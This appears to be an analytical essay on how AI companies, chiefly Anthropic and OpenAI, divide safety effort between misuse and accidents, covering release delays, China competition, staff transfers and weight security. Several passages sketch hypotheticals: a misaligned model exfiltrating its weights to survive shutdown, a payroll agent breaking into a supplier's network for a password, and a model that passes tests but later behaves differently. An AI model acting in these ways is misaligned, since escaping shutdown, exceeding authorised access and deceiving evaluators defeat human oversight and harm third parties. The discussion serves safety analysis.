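In the model, delaying pretraining has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. A waiting period matters more because it recurs with every new AI model, but Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait adds only about four months in total, since researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures are rough, and Lifland says his cover a wide range of possible outcomes.

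The length of a delay doesn't fully measure the value of a step meant to protect weights and improve alignment. In the earlier formula, six weeks of good security work could lower *m* without delaying powerful AI. But Amodei has also argued that slowing progress by a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and his company's delays are tiny compared with that.

The forecast also weakens the argument from competition. If the delay sets Anthropic back by only a few days in dangerous capabilities, the company loses little ground in the race that worries Amodei most, and it might lose little from a longer delay too. His word "substantial" fits the commercial race better, because a company that launches its next product six weeks late may lose customers. There was no sign of such a loss in the share price, which rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, partly because index funds had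 to buy the stock that day.

Lifland agrees with Amodei that losing to China matters, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead. He therefore sees an agreement with China as probably necessary. He would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing. Amodei and Lifland differ mainly over how long they expect it to take to learn to align superintelligence, which nobody knows.

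Whether a delay helps China also depends on what a company delays. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. One way they follow it is distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one. If American companies hold back finished models for longer, Chinese companies have less to copy, so the gap may stay the same or widen. Restrictions on American computing power or research use up part of the lead, though ChinaTalk doubts that they would use up all of it. On this account, fear of China is a poor reason to shorten Anthropic's pause on releases, and a somewhat better reason to limit delays to training.

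### Moving people between projects

Anthropic's delay also shows how quickly a company can reassign its staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The first group came mainly from three teams that train and run its models. Because Anthropic had many engineers working on other things, it could add to its work on both accidents and misuse without moving people from one to the other.

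A small charity or government office can't make a transfer like this, so crowding out is more likely there than inside a rich company. But the transfer does not show that Anthropic's safety projects have stopped competing with each other for staff. Somebody still has to decide how many of the 100 people go to each project, and Mathur gives only the total.

The share of effort that goes to accidents depends heavily on how one classifies the work. Suppose 100 people are divided equally among four kinds of project, including alignment, monitoring and security. If only alignment counts as work on accidents, the share is 25 percent. If monitoring also counts, because it catches models that misbehave, the share is 50 percent. If security counts too, because it can stop a model from copying itself, the share is 75 percent.

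The same difficulty affects counts of published research. About half of the posts that Britain's AI Security Institute published after its renaming fitted neither misuse nor loss of control, and many of those covered testing methods, which can serve both. A study that counted all these posts as alignment research would reach a very different conclusion from one that left them out.

The same organisation can also put money into different concerns. OpenAI helps pay for the British government's Alignment Project while competing for the lead in AI. Coefficient Giving has funded work on catastrophic risks as well as research organisations that, according to Transformer, influenced thinking in Washington about a race with China.

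Leaders in AI safety treat the division of funds as a choice. At the 2026 summit, most of those whose answers were published wanted the field to spend more on preventing human takeover, and there was no similar demand for more work on misaligned AI. Their answers were about additional spending, so they don't show how these leaders had divided earlier funds.

### Work that serves both concerns, and work that doesn't

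Protecting a model's weights is the clearest example of work that serves both concerns. Someone who steals them can run the model on their own computers, remove its safeguards and use it to attack people. A misaligned model that copied its own weights to an outside computer could keep running after its developer shut down the original. In both cases the weights have to leave the company's systems, so limiting a computing cluster's outside connections makes both harder.

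Anthropic has built highly restricted clusters of this kind for its most sensitive models, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It mainly describes the clusters as a defence against hackers, and it also wants to protect its algorithmic secrets. Security spending motivated by fear of a rival can therefore provide some protection against accidents, even if nobody in charge of the budget is thinking about misaligned AI. Unlike a thief, though, the model is already inside and may have permission to use many of the company's tools, so Anthropic would need to monitor its own models even if no hacker could reach them.

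Tests of dangerous abilities are also relevant to both misuse and accidents. A test that shows whether a model can break into a well-defended network shows what a criminal could do with it and what it could do if it went wrong. OpenAI could therefore use one Critical rating to justify safeguards against both. The test doesn't show whether the model would attack without being told to, so OpenAI also needed its alignment evaluations.

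Misuse classifiers do much less to prevent accidents, because they look for signs that a user wants help with something dangerous. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix its payroll software, and the agent breaks into a supplier's network to get a password it needs. The request was harmless, so a filter that checks only requests would find nothing to block. A filter that also checks the agent's actions might detect the break-in, but someone would have to design it to do that.

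Training a model to stay within its authorised task has the opposite limitation. It would help with the payroll agent, but not with a criminal who authorises the attack himself. A model that follows instructions more faithfully may be more useful to him. Work on one of these problems therefore contributes little to the other, and a company with a fixed number of engineers has to choose between them.

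Companies have a commercial reason to work first on problems that block sales. Anthropic can't release its newest models generally until its classifiers improve, so improving them brings in revenue sooner. OpenAI's alignment tests gave it a similar reason to work on GPT-6.1 Astra's failures. The kind of accident Hubinger fears, in which a model passes every test but behaves differently once it is more capable, doesn't block sales, so companies have no comparable deadline for addressing it.
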